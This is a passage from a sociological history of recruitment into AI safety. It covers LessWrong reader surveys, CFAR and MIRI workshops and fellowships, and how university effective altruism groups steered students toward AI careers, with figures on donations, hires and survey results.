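Some longtime members had feared that fans of a children's fantasy would lower the quality of discussion. Answers to four reasoning questions in the 2012 survey gave little support to this. Readers who had come through the novel got 64 per cent right, against 66 per cent for people who had come by other routes. Overcoming Bias veterans scored 74 per cent, but they had also had longer to learn.

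The novel reached people who would never have opened an economist's blog. They only had to enjoy a story, and by the time they reached the forum they already liked the forum's way of thinking. This is close to the order Munson found among anti-abortion activists, except that a book drew people in, and they could read it without meeting anyone.

### Who answered the surveys

Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong's readers in most years since 2009. Anyone who saw the link could answer, so the results describe readers keen enough on the site to fill in a questionnaire. The number of replies has varied greatly.

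| | 2012 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,195 | 558 | 279 |
| Mean age | 27.8 | 30.5 | 32.0 |
| Male | 89.2% | 89.3% | 91.6% |
| Students | 40.7% | 26.1% | 18.9% |
| Work on AI or study it | 3.3% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Found the site through the novel | 22.1% | 28.5% | 21.9% |
| Found the site through a friend | 12.4% | 11.1% | 12.7% |

In 2012 more than half the survey respondents lived in the United States. Besides students, they included many programmers, and 29 per cent worked in or studied practical computing. Another 17 per cent were in mathematics or engineering. By 2022 the mean age had reached 30, according to *2022 Survey Results*, though only 186 people replied that year.

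In most of the groups that Snow and his colleagues studied, personal contacts had brought in the majority of recruits. On LessWrong, only about one respondent in eight had arrived that way, and the share was nearly the same in 2024 as in 2012. Most of the rest had come through something written, such as a link on another blog, the novel or a search engine. By this measure LessWrong resembles Hare Krishna, the exception among Snow's groups. The comparison is not quite fair, because Snow's figures are for people who joined a movement, which is a much bigger step than finding a website. Still, it shows that a movement's ideas can reach many people without a friend to introduce them.

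After years of Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong, most respondents to a 2012 survey of the forum still did not rank AI, his main worry, as the most likely catastrophe. Alexander asked them which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100. Engineered pandemics came first with 23 per cent, then environmental collapse with 14.5 per cent. "Unfriendly AI" was third with 13.5 per cent, just ahead of nuclear war.

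The 13.5 per cent who ranked AI above every other danger came to 160 people. The field then had only a handful of full-time workers, so 160 people would have been a large pool to recruit from, even if nearly all of them went on with their ordinary lives.

### Is a forum a micromobilization context?

A forum isn't local, but it may still offer what McAdam and colleagues found in churches and dorms: a shared view of the problem, some organization and the rewards of belonging.

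LessWrong does fairly well on those counts for people who took part. They shared a diagnosis and a language, moderators and regulars kept order, and a good comment brought esteem from people whose opinion the writer valued. Contact could also last for years. The median respondent in 2012 had used the site for two years and spent ten minutes a day on it, or about 60 hours a year, which is more than most people would spend at a weekend retreat. The movement's leading advocate also answered undergraduates' questions there, and readers often tested the advocate's opinions in public.

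Yudkowsky lacked the standing of the advocates Frickel and Gross had in mind. He had no university post or degree, and his approval counted for little with computer science departments.

The case is much weaker for people who only read. They might feel they knew Yudkowsky or Hanson well, though neither man knew they existed. Nobody could invite them by name, notice that they had stopped coming, or ask what was holding them back. Even among those who wrote, many used pseudonyms. In 2012, 18 per cent of survey respondents posted under their real names, and 70 per cent had never been to a readers' meetup.

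The forum was a micromobilization context for perhaps a few hundred regulars and something closer to a magazine for everyone else. But a LessWrong reader who wanted to join the conversation could register and reply that evening. Movements that recruit through print have nothing quite like this, because a magazine reader has to write to the editor and hope to be published.

### Online ties and costly acts

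Sociologists were arguing about online organizing well before LessWrong existed. In *Social Movement Networks Virtual and Real* (2000), Mario Diani expected electronic communication to help mainly where people already had offline ties. He thought it would make existing networks quicker and cheaper to run, but doubted that it could by itself create the trust and common identity that people need before they take risks together.

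Jennifer Earl and Katrina Kimport were more optimistic in *Digitally Enabled Social Change* (2011), a study of online petitions, boycotts and letter-writing campaigns. They wrote that the web makes it much easier to organize and take part, and lets people act together without being in the same place at the same time. They argued that older theories no longer fit where organizers make full use of both advantages, because those theories assume that participation is difficult and needs an organization to support it.

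Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg went further in *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012). They had watched protests such as Occupy Wall Street grow quickly without strong organizations or a detailed common programme. People took an easily personalized theme, such as "we are the 99 per cent", and passed it on to people they knew with their own stories and pictures. The digital network did much of the coordinating that organizations once did, and nobody had to adopt a group identity first.

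The journalist Malcolm Gladwell had argued the opposite in *Small Change*, a 2010 essay in *The New Yorker*. Relying on McAdam's finding about close ties among the Freedom Summer volunteers, he argued that social media consist of weak ties, which are good for spreading information but seldom lead anyone to do something dangerous or expensive. *The Structure of Online Activism* (2014), by Kevin Lewis, Kurt Gray and Jens Meierhenrich, supports him. It reports that well under 1 per cent of the more than a million members of a Facebook campaign about Darfur had ever given money through it.

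None of these accounts fits LessWrong very well. The campaigns Earl and Kimport studied took a few minutes of a supporter's time, and the slogans in Bennett and Segerberg's cases needed no study. LessWrong's regulars expected newcomers to read hundreds of essays and drop some of their favourite opinions. The site was easy to find, but people who put in that much work to join had already shown some commitment.

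Donations are one test of Gladwell's argument. In the 2012 survey, 961 people said how much they had given that year to the Singularity Institute or to its sister organization, which ran reasoning workshops. They reported an average of $309, or about $297,000 in total. The Darfur campaign, with a thousand times as many members, raised roughly $100,000 over nearly three years. But at least three quarters of the LessWrong respondents gave nothing, and the figures vary so widely that a few very large gifts must account for much of the total. Gladwell could fairly reply that the big donors may have known the institute's staff personally, and the survey doesn't show whether they did.

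A change of career is a harder test of Earl and Kimport's argument about lower costs. Suppose a programmer of 25 reads the Sequences and concludes that AI is the most important problem in the world. To work on it, they may have to give up a good salary, move to California and explain the decision to their parents. The argument explains little here, because the web made it very easy to find out about the work but did not make these steps any easier.

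The forum could do some of what Passy says friends do for a recruit. Over months, it could shape what the programmer cared about, probably better than most friends could, and it could carry news of an opening at the institute. It was worse at the last stage, when the programmer wanted to know whether they were good enough, whether others like them had done this without regret, and whether anyone would help if it went wrong. A stranger's encouraging comment helped somewhat, but someone who had met the programmer could give a better answer. The parents, whose objections McAdam and Paulsen would want to know about, also spoke to the programmer in person.

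Luke Muehlhauser went from reading LessWrong to running the Singularity Institute. He wrote a blog called *Common Sense Atheism*, became absorbed in LessWrong, and began to post there prolifically. He joined the institute as an intern in 2011 and was running it by the end of the year. In the 2012 survey, his old blog tied for first among blogs that had sent readers to LessWrong. Reading LessWrong changed his mind, and his posts made him visible to people who could hire him. But he also worked alongside them before they gave him the job, so his case can't show that reading and posting online would have been enough.

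That problem is general, because for years nearly all the jobs were in one or two small organizations, and anyone who got one had met the staff by then. A better test would copy McAdam's design by starting with forum readers who had applied for a job or a fellowship in AI safety, then comparing those who already knew someone in the field with those who knew only the writing. The reader surveys don't allow this comparison. In 2024, 34 of 268 respondents had definitely found a job or an employee through the LessWrong community, but the question covered work of any kind and didn't cover how the two sides had met.

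Diani's position seems the strongest, with one amendment. He was probably right that the most demanding steps usually needed contact in person, but he underestimated how far strangers could go before that point if they had enough to read and somebody to argue with. Gladwell, in contrasting strong and weak ties, also overlooks how many people a forum can reach. If a forum had ten thousand readers and three in a thousand changed careers, that would match the thirty or so researchers who came out of the early phage courses, and a rate that low would be hard to detect in a survey.

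### Decline and revival

In 2012 one survey respondent described LessWrong as "dying". That was premature, but growth had already slowed. Replies to the survey had risen by less than 10 per cent in a year, after increasing more than sixfold between 2009 and 2011. Around 2013 Yudkowsky was giving most of his attention to fiction, and Alexander started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, which soon had a large following. Other regulars moved to Facebook, Tumblr or their own blogs. By 2016 the survey's organizers were calling it a "diaspora" survey, according to the list of titles in LessWrong's *Surveys*. It drew 3,083 replies, the most ever, because the organizers had sought out readers who had left.

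Many people stayed involved after leaving the forum. By then they had met in person or had joined effective altruism, where a 2014 survey put LessWrong among the three most common places members had first heard of the movement. But the dispersal made it harder for newcomers to join. A reader who arrived in 2015 could still read the Sequences, but hardly anyone was left in the comments to argue with.

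Volunteers ran LessWrong as a blog in 2009, but by 2022 it had paid staff. A new team led by Oliver Habryka rebuilt the software and relaunched the site in 2018. According to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong, the team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, and LessWrong had received nearly $1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022.

Also in 2018 the team opened the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Only approved members can post there directly, but every post also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment, and members can promote good comments and posts to the Alignment Forum. A student with no contacts can therefore reply to a professional researcher's latest work and, if the reply is good enough, have other researchers read it. This again gave readers a way to become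 authors, and they could now go on to enter a profession that had hardly existed in 2009.

The research also changed LessWrong. Asked in 2023 whether the site's turn towards AI had been good for the world, readers gave an average rating of 6.7 out of 10. "AI content" was a common answer for both the best and the worst thing about the site. A year later, 24 per cent of respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, 29 per cent said "sorta" and 47 per cent said no.

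LessWrong remains a small website by commercial standards. Similarweb (2026) ranked it 38,129th in the world for January 2026 and estimated that a typical visit lasted just under four minutes and covered three pages.

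## Meetups and workshops for forum readers, 2009–2019

Some LessWrong readers also met in person at meetups they organized in their own cities. Most attendees had read the same essays, so strangers had something to talk about at once. Few groups left a record of what became of their members. Boston is an exception, because the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that began running reasoning workshops in 2012, later wrote up what happened there.

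Forum readers in Boston met monthly in 2010, according to case studies that CFAR (2017) published about its own influence. The group became much more active between 2011 and 2013, after many members had attended a workshop and got to know readers from the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2013 several of them moved into a shared house they called Citadel, where they put up visitors, practised reasoning techniques and discussed threats to humanity.

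Before 2011, Victoria Krakovna had mainly read the community's writing online and had not thought much about AI safety. That summer she met some of the Boston readers at a trial workshop, and in the autumn she moved to Boston for a doctorate and joined them. Talking with them made her take the risk from AI more seriously. She helped found Citadel, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and physicist Max Tegmark visited in 2013. In March 2014, Krakovna, Tallinn, Tegmark and two others founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats to human survival. At the institute's conference in January 2015 she met the leaders of the AI company DeepMind, and she later joined its safety team.

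CFAR was unlikely to write a case study about a Boston reader who attended a few meetups and lost interest, so Krakovna's story can't show how often meetups led readers to work on AI safety. Krakovna herself thought only that she would have been less likely to work on AI safety without the Boston community.

### Visiting fellows

From 2009 the Singularity Institute also invited readers to California. Anna Salamon, who had worked there since 2008, asked for volunteers in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009). She wrote that 15 LessWrong readers had just spent the summer in a big house in Santa Clara, with whiteboards and a set of projects. Applicants only had to send a short email to begin with. Salamon offered them room, board and airfare if needed, but no stipend. For the next summer, the Singularity Institute (2010) would take people for as little as a week.

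One member of the 2009 group commented under Salamon's notice that they had worked on a conference website and a forecasting tool, written papers with two other members, read a great deal, played games and argued about decision theory. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), the institute said the programme cost about $15,000 a month.

In 2011 the Singularity Institute ran a more structured program, the *Rationality Boot Camp*, a ten-week course in mental skills, some of them social. For example, participants practised making requests they knew people would refuse, to get over their fear of refusal. The organizers told participants to do any reading before they arrived, because the forum already had plenty of text and they wanted to use the time together for things people couldn't get from it.

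According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, CFAR grew out of Salamon's attempt to overcome the dismissive reactions to AI risk that Yudkowsky had met with for years. She volunteered for the task in 2011.

### People who were nearly convinced

CFAR's ordinary workshop lasted four days, and the average age of participants was about 27. Instructors taught methods for making plans, settling disagreements and working out one's own motives. They spent little time on AI, but they watched for people who might suit the Singularity Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Most participants paid to attend, and nine workshops in 2014 brought in about $435,000, roughly half of what CFAR spent that year.

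Benya Fallenstein attended a workshop in July 2013. She was a doctoral student in Vienna who had already done research with MIRI. MIRI had discussed hiring her, but she could not bring herself to leave her degree and did not quite know why. Shortly after the workshop, she talked it through with a CFAR staff member, decided the drawbacks were fixable and took the job.

Fallenstein in turn brought in Nate Soares, who had worked through several textbooks from MIRI's recommended list, preparation he needed to get into one of its workshops. Fallenstein noticed him there and asked about him, which led MIRI to recruit him in 2014. Soares thought he would otherwise have taken at least two more years to get involved. By 2015 he was MIRI's director.

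CFAR asked other MIRI researchers what they would have done without its workshops. Patrick LaVictoire guessed that CFAR had raised his chance of joining MIRI from about 30 to 60 per cent. Jessica Taylor thought she would probably have joined eventually, but put the chance that she wouldn't have at 10 to 50 per cent. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematics student who had already made progress on MIRI's problems, thought he would most likely have joined anyway, half a year later. LaVictoire admitted that people are bad at answering questions like these, but all three answers suggest that the workshops mostly affected people who were already close to a decision, rather like the applicants in McAdam's study of Freedom Summer.

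Stephanie Zolayvar was a software engineer at Google in Seattle who donated mostly to global poverty charities. At CFAR's events she got to know people who had taken jobs in the causes they cared about, and she began to think she could do the same. In 2015 she left Google and moved to the Bay Area, where she joined a start-up building a website for discussing subjects such as existential risk.

### MIRI's research workshops

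In 2013, MIRI began looking for the mathematicians it needed by inviting people to work on its problems for a week. An experiment with four researchers in November 2012 had produced a good result, which persuaded the staff to hold more workshops.

MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports five workshops that year, each with 8 to 13 participants. The first lasted three weeks, though only five people stayed throughout, and the others lasted a week each. Each workshop began with a day or two of tutorials on the open problems, and then the group tried to solve some of them. Yudkowsky was MIRI's only full-time researcher at the end of the year, so visitors did most of the work.

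MIRI's workshops were open to applicants it did not already know. In the second half of 2013, MIRI received 227 serious applications and judged 60 promising. Of those 60, 23 attended a workshop that year, and about half of them had previously had little or no contact with MIRI. Altogether, 35 researchers took part. MIRI expected to hire two of them, and the December meeting alone led to seven technical reports.

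Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, had hoped that participants would go home and continue the research independently, but fewer did so than he had expected. The participants were nearly all under 30 and had published little. Fifteen had doctorates, but only three held a faculty post. He wanted more experienced people, who would know the related results and how to write papers that reviewers accept.

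The workshops soon grew longer and focused more on training. In the summer of 2015, MIRI paid CFAR to run a three-week fellows programme and also held six research workshops. In *An Astounding Year* (2015), MIRI described the aim as loosening a "talent bottleneck". According to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016), these events led directly to two job offers, one to Garrabrant, who rushed through the rest of his doctorate in five months to take it. MIRI's research team doubled from three to six that year. MIRI also sponsored 36 "MIRIx" events, where groups elsewhere worked on MIRI's research problems.

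In 2018 over 170 people applied for 30 places on the summer programme, up from 50 for 20 places the year before. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* describes an extended retreat with some of CFAR's usual classes, an overview of MIRI's views and several days of research alongside its staff.

### Muehlhauser's interview with Frickel

In July 2014, between the early workshops and the fellows programme, Muehlhauser interviewed the sociologist Scott Frickel about scientific/intellectual movements. Muehlhauser ran a small institute that aimed to found a research field, so he had an obvious use for a theory of how such fields succeed. He asked who, apart from other sociologists, might eventually apply this research. Frickel replied that if one thought of the theory as a recipe for changing a field, the product was "still under development". He expected the most likely users to be academics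 who wanted to redirect research in their own disciplines.

The interview shows only that MIRI's director knew the theory, including its claim about access to recruits. He quoted that claim but did not ask Frickel about it, and neither man discussed MIRI's workshops. The interview cannot have inspired the workshops, which had already been running for well over a year.

Muehlhauser had also reached similar conclusions from experience. His 2013 review already recommended attracting more senior researchers and describing MIRI's problems in terms that mathematicians and philosophers would recognize, much as Frickel and Gross would have advised. He may have found their theory interesting because it matched what he had just been through. There is no good evidence that anyone at MIRI designed a programme from it.

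### Workshops for computer scientists

In 2018 MIRI and CFAR started AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of free workshops. MIRI's newer research needed programmers as well as mathematicians. The workshops were by invitation, and MIRI (2018) called them very useful for getting to know people it might hire. About half the teaching was CFAR's usual material, and the other half was about AI.

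In *AIRCS workshop: how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, Arthur, a French computer scientist, describes the workshop as an applicant. He had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and then the Sequences. After meeting LessWrong readers at a weekend in Europe, he thought he would love to work at MIRI if its staff were like them. He applied in 2019 after Yudkowsky shared a post encouraging software engineers to do so. He took an online quiz, had two hour-long calls with a researcher and did a two-day programming task, for which MIRI paid him. MIRI then flew him to California.

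The workshop lasted four days and five nights. Sessions took 70 minutes, with 20-minute breaks and longer ones for meals. A typical workshop had about 15 participants, split into two to four groups of roughly four to eight people, each with one teacher. The groups changed constantly, and everyone met everyone. Some sessions covered techniques for examining one's own beliefs. In others, which the staff called circling, people sat together and tried to describe what they were feeling at that moment. Participants gave their own talks on two occasions, and there was a party on the last night.

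In one session Salamon asked the group to list reasons thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea, and someone answered that people might panic and be unable to do anything. Arthur came away believing she had given them a rule against describing the danger to anyone who hadn't asked. Salamon replied under his post that this was only her own habit, and that she thought people took in a difficult subject better at their own pace.

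The workshops were expensive. MIRI spent about $3.75 million in 2018, compared with a budget of $2.1 million the year before, and its *2018 in review* (2019) lists recruitment first among the reasons for the increase. MIRI ran eight of the workshops that year. One participant joined the staff and four became interns, and MIRI thought that about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Another eight workshops followed in 2019, and MIRI (2019) planned ten for 2020.

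At the end of 2019, CFAR (2019) counted six participants whom MIRI had hired, and 12 who had taken a job or internship in technical safety research anywhere. It thought the workshops had played a real part in nine of those 12 cases. Three of the 12 had already left their positions. The 16 workshops had about 15 places each, or about 240 in total, so roughly one place in 20 led to a position within two years.

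### Pressure and dependence

Arthur was applying for a job throughout the workshop. During the circling sessions, he felt that the staff wanted him to be as honest as possible about his feelings while they were deciding whether to offer him an internship, which he found extremely awkward. When he asked critical questions about AI risk, a member of MIRI's staff told him he did not really understand it. MIRI turned him down half a week after the workshop.

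The recruiter answered Arthur publicly. He agreed that the workshop had made the difference, because Arthur had turned out to know too little about AI safety, and said he wished he knew how to handle the awkwardness better. He also thought he had warned Arthur beforehand. Salamon wrote that the staff kept making small adjustments in response to comments like Arthur's. Arthur said that he had enjoyed the week and did not mean to complain.

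Another reader replied that the problem was much wider than MIRI, and that people at large social events in the Bay Area often had to ignore how much an evening could affect their chances of a job. This follows from the way these communities recruited. Someone who had moved to California after a workshop might live with other participants, make most of their friends among them and hope to work for one of the few organizations that employed them. A failed application could therefore make life at home uncomfortable, which would be less likely in a larger field. Critics had long called the community a cult, and Arthur could see why ("after all, they ask for money to save the world"), but he found it hard to worry about that while MIRI was paying him.

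The strain on CFAR's own staff is better documented. Of 13 long-term employees who had left by the end of 2019, five said burnout was a substantial reason. They spent about a third of their workdays at workshops, where they worked nearly all their waking hours. CFAR considered holding workshops in three-month blocks, with a month off after each. A former employee who left fairly burnt out doubted that a shortage of support staff was the cause. CFAR also acknowledged mistakes in how it dealt with one person in its community, and said it had investigated these mistakes and then changed its rules on hiring, admissions and conduct.

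### Summer camps

The same circle of people taught mathematically gifted teenagers at summer camps. CFAR ran the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) until 2018. ESPR followed an American camp called SPARC, which cost $62,000 in 2014, excluding staff. Two technology companies and MIRI covered that amount. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that financed much of AI safety, gave $340,000 for ESPR in May 2017, according to Timelines Wiki. In 2019 ESPR became independent under Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Oxford who had helped to start the Czech rationalist and effective altruist community.

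A camp of this kind is a slow way to find researchers, because a 17-year-old needs years of study before anyone could hire them, and by 2019 it was too early to judge the results. The camp recruited adults faster. Luke Raskopf taught at ESPR in 2017, began an internship at CFAR in January 2018 and then joined the staff, as CFAR's *May Newsletter* reported.

### Attempts to measure the effects

CFAR ran a small randomized trial in 2012, but its larger study, Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study*, had no control group. It surveyed 196 people shortly before a workshop and 135 of them again about a year later. By then they were a little happier and felt less stuck. Their satisfaction with work had risen by 0.36 of a standard deviation, and the largest change, 0.45, was in how well they said they planned and finished projects. They showed no sign of having become less prone to cognitive biases, though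 the sample was too small to settle the question.

Keys also asked participants how many people they had seen in the past week, how many they could confide in and how many would put them up for a night. These numbers hardly changed, and neither did participants' satisfaction with their friendships. This is evidence against the idea that the workshops worked by giving people more friends. But a participant who loses touch with an old classmate and becomes close to someone at MIRI has the same number of friends as before, and may be much more likely to change careers.

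People might have improved in a year anyway. Keys tested this by comparing people who answered the second survey after about six months with those who answered after more than a year. The second group had improved no more than the first, which counts against steady growth as the explanation but doesn't rule out that people sign up when their lives are going badly and then recover.

In a later review of alumni careers, CFAR staff judged that 159 of the 894 people who were alumni by June 2017 were doing more good because of CFAR (CFAR, 2017). The threshold was fairly low, since an extra $5,000 in donations could be enough. Only 43 alumni, just under 5 per cent of the total, had worked with MIRI or taken concrete steps towards a career in technical AI safety, although about half the alumni had not answered the survey.

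Its staff then interviewed some of the most successful. Twelve of the people they profiled worked on AI safety. All 12 had known about the subject before their first workshop, and eight already had a major interest in it. Participants who already belonged to the rationalist or effective altruist communities were also more than twice as likely to be among the 159. Hardly any of the participants who went on to work in AI safety first learned about it at the workshops, having come across it earlier through writing or friends.

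In 2019 CFAR looked at the 66 technical researchers at MIRI, two university centres and the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended some kind of workshop, but CFAR claimed a causal role in the careers of only some of them, at least 15. Even 15 would be a large share for such a small organization. But CFAR was assessing its own work, and it conceded that neither its staff nor the participants could be very confident about what would have happened otherwise.

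### Where the recruits went

The phage course also brought beginners together with the few people who knew a new subject, but its students had university departments to go back to, where they could become professors and teach the methods to their own students.

MIRI's recruits tended to leave academia. Fallenstein gave up her doctorate and Garrabrant passed up a postdoctoral post in combinatorics. Krakovna did need a doctorate, because DeepMind required one. MIRI made some academic allies, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who became an adviser in 2015. Its interns held a joint workshop with interns from Russell's centre in 2018. But MIRI's researchers had no doctoral students to train, so MIRI had to find each new researcher through another round of workshops.

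By the end of 2018, MIRI also kept its research private by default, so a new staff member often could not have shown their work to colleagues elsewhere.

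## Effective altruism groups at universities, 2011–2023

Effective altruism groups at universities reached people earlier than the CFAR and MIRI workshops, which were mostly for people who already knew the argument about AI risk. The groups often met students in their first year and usually began by talking to them about charity. Some of those students were working on AI safety a few years later.

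### From donations to careers

The groups grew out of Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill launched in November 2009. Its members pledge a significant share of their income to cost-effective charities. According to the organization's *Our history*, 64 people joined within a year. Supporters started chapters in Cambridge, York, London and other places. The first American chapter opened at Rutgers University in December 2010 with a lecture by the philosopher Peter Singer. A Princeton chapter held its first event in April 2011, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly.

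In February 2011 members of the same circle quietly launched 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization named after the number of hours in a typical working life. According to *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, an insider's account, this moved attention in Oxford from charity to the wider question of how to live ethically. The same people founded the Centre for Effective Altruism that year as an umbrella for both organizations, according to its *About CEA*, and came up with the movement's name in the process.

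The groups' shift in focus from donations to careers mattered a great deal for AI safety. The field had very few researchers and needed more of them more than it needed money, and undergraduates had little to donate but were still planning their careers.

Giving What We Can's chapters became effective altruism groups around 2017, according to a comment under Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*. In 2019 the most active groups included those at Oxford, Harvard, Stanford and Yale (The New Journal, *How to Solve Everything*, 2019). *The Future Fund Runs Out* (The Yale Herald, 2024) reports more than 200 chapters worldwide.

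### Stalls and speakers

Ben Kuhn co-ran Harvard's group in its early years and in 2014 wrote up what he had learned. He first advertised at the student activities fair with a giving game, in which passers-by chose one of three charities and the group gave it a dollar. He thought the idea of finding the best ways to improve the world sounded crazy, and students could tell. In three hours at the stall, the group recruited one person who came to more than one meeting.

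Kuhn did better once he stopped apologizing, and better still with famous speakers. About a fifth of the strangers he emailed gave a talk, and one year's speakers included Singer and Jaan Tallinn. The group then built a "philanthropy fellowship" around the talks. Students applied, had a short interview and promised to attend the whole series, and in return they could have dinner with the speakers. Kuhn rejected almost nobody, but he thought that applying made students value their place more and that the promise kept them coming when coursework piled up.

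Kuhn's group also ran a small experiment with the giving game. Some students saw three charities that fight global poverty. Others saw one of those three, one that supports the wider charitable effort, and one that works on threats to human survival. Students who saw the mixed list were significantly less likely to leave an email address. Leaving an email address is a very small commitment, and the two lists differed in more than one way, but the result suggests that a stall about human extinction would have found fewer recruits than one about poverty, at least at Harvard in 2014.

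### The introductory programme

By the late 2010s, students usually entered effective altruism through a reading programme of seven to nine weeks. Organizers called it a fellowship, though it was a small seminar. Harvard's students rewrote theirs in 2018, named it Arete after a Greek word for excellence, and shared the materials with anyone who wanted them. Within a year, clubs at MIT, Duke, Stanford and several other universities had adopted the programme.

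Participants read for about an hour each week, filled in a short form and discussed the reading over dinner. They also met organizers one to one and wrote a blog post. Of the 45 people who took part at Harvard in 2018–19, 43 finished and about half stayed involved with the club. Seventeen people finished Yale's programme in spring 2021, but only four stayed involved.

In *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* (2023), student reporters Scott and Wall-Feng described a Harvard session on global health. Two undergraduates led it and four took part. They discussed counterfactual impact, the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a soup kitchen already has plenty of volunteers, one more hardly changes how many people eat. Each participant then chose among GiveWell's four top charities. One wondered whether growing vegetables rich in vitamin A might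 be better than handing out supplements. The reporters thought the session felt like a university class.

A discussion leader can see when somebody is confused or has stopped turning up. But these leaders were students too, and often knew only a little more than the people they were teaching.

Organizers weren't very good at predicting who would stay. Students from Yale, McGill and Northeastern ran the programme online in the summer of 2020 and received 80 applications for 16 places. Their *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective* recommended their selection criteria to other groups. They later added a correction because they had found that their selection process did not predict who became engaged.

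### How the ranking of causes led to AI

Participants learned a method for comparing problems before they discussed AI. One of Harvard's readings expressed it as a product of three quantities, which in words is roughly:

*good done per extra dollar = good done by solving 1% of the problem × share of the problem solved by a 1% increase in resources × percentage increase in resources from one extra dollar*

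The three terms stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness. The same reasoning applies to people as well as money. One more researcher increases a field of 50 people by 2 per cent, but a field of 50,000 by only 0.002 per cent, which gives neglected problems a large advantage.

Global poverty scores higher on tractability than AI safety, because charities already know how to prevent malaria cheaply, while nobody knows how much difference more AI safety research will make. But AI safety was extremely neglected in the 2010s, and it is enormously important to anyone who accepts longtermism, the view that future people matter as much as people alive today. Future people may vastly outnumber those alive today, so on this view preventing extinction would outweigh almost any other good deed. Harvard's programme reached longtermism in its fifth week. The group also ran a reading group on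 *The Precipice*, in which Ord put the risk from AI over the next century at one in ten, higher than any other risk.

Students could also become concerned about AI without accepting longtermism. In 2022 Nikola Jurkovic, who became president of Harvard's group, assumed a 50 per cent chance of superhuman AI by 2045 and at least a 10 per cent chance that it would then kill people like him. He concluded that AI was already one of the more likely causes of death for people of college age.

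One person influenced this way was Ryan Kidd, who was doing a doctorate in physics and helping to run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland. He began with climate activism, moved on to modelling nuclear winter, and turned to AI after reading *The Precipice*. He now helps lead a training programme for AI safety researchers.

Each step in the argument is open to doubt. A student may think that nobody can foresee the effects of an action centuries ahead, or that Ord's estimate of one in ten is little better than a guess. The philosopher Shelly Kagan taught a seminar at Yale in 2021 with readings for and against longtermism, and effective altruists added his reading list to their own collection of teaching materials.

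The groups may also have come to focus on AI mainly because of who stayed in them, rather than because of the argument. *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), by Dave, a student who had just resigned as president of Columbia's group, offers this explanation. The programme covered charities and animals first, then existential risk, longtermism and AI. Dave thought that participants who found the later weeks convincing tended to stay, while those who had liked the earlier weeks decided there was no place for them. Over a few years, this would turn a club about doing good into one about AI, even if no member changed their mind. Dave suspected that he was overestimating discussion leaders' influence, since the keenest members had mostly arrived with similar views.

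Zazie Huml nearly left Harvard's group because they wanted to work on global health and found the group "only focused on longtermism and AI". Someone then told Huml that the group would support a project if they started one, and Huml went on to head a study of lead exposure in poorer countries.

A commenter on Dave's post offered a more practical explanation. Donors can pay for bed nets without a community devoted to them, but in a field as new as AI safety, money achieves little without people who can work out for themselves what needs doing. Funders of student groups will therefore get more from a recruit to AI safety than from a recruit to global health. Another commenter warned that the community could fill up with people who worked on existential risk whether or not it deserved priority.

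### One-to-ones, conferences and career advice

Organizers also recruited in private conversation. Jurkovic advised that when another student asked what they were studying, they should mention that they were still working out how to do the most good. If the student seemed enthusiastic, they could suggest the introductory programme. Jurkovic and four friends held parties for the group on Saturdays.

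Keen members could then apply to a conference. The Centre for Effective Altruism ran the main series, EA Global, and helped local organizers put on smaller ones called EAGx. People went less for the lectures than for one-to-one meetings, which they arranged in advance. Dave flew to San Francisco for EA Global three months after getting involved and had about thirty of these meetings. He then went to a five-day retreat for people who ran groups. Almost everyone he met there thought AI safety was the most important cause, and by the time he went home he thought so too.

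Students used 80,000 Hours for career advice. They could read its guides, listen to its podcast or apply for a free call with an adviser, who helped them compare options and sometimes introduced them to people in the field. Many found it before finding a group. Among people in Sleegers and Moss's survey who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, the most common way of finding it was through their own search, for instance for "ethical careers".

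Catherine, who later applied to work at Open Philanthropy, took most of these steps. They found 80,000 Hours before university while searching for career advice, and then read MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. This reading led them to the group at Oxford, where they helped run events and made friends who cared about AI safety, argued with them about it and got them interested in it. Someone from the group told Catherine to apply for a summer research fellowship on existential risks, much as Szilard had sent the eighteen-year-old to the phage course. Catherine then did a second fellowship, in AI governance, which they found even more useful.

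### Paid organizers

Like most student clubs, the early effective altruism groups ran on unpaid work. The Centre for Effective Altruism then began to pay some organizers, giving priority to "focus universities", which it chose mainly for their record of producing influential graduates, such as Nobel prize winners and politicians. The Centre reported that 13 of 17 groups at these universities had funding for a part-time or full-time organizer in the 2021–22 academic year, compared with six the year before. In November 2021 Cambridge had the equivalent of 3.5 full-time organizers and Oxford had two, while Princeton and Caltech had none.

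The Centre for Effective Altruism also looked for graduates to run groups full-time. Its advertisement offered at least two years' employment and the chance to build a "Campus Centre". The Centre's *The recruitment opportunity* sets out the reasoning. By a rough estimate from 80,000 Hours, a person in one of the most impactful jobs creates millions of dollars of value a year. The best organizers might help produce ten such people annually, so one organizer could be worth tens of millions. The document includes the caveat that many recruits would have found their way into such jobs without help, which would reduce the figure several-fold. The return on one salary would still be huge, but this conclusion depends on the rough estimate from 80,000 Hours.

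*Building a Campus EA Group in No Time*, a guide for student organizers, suggests that someone who leads one other person to take up an impactful career may have doubled their own lifetime impact.

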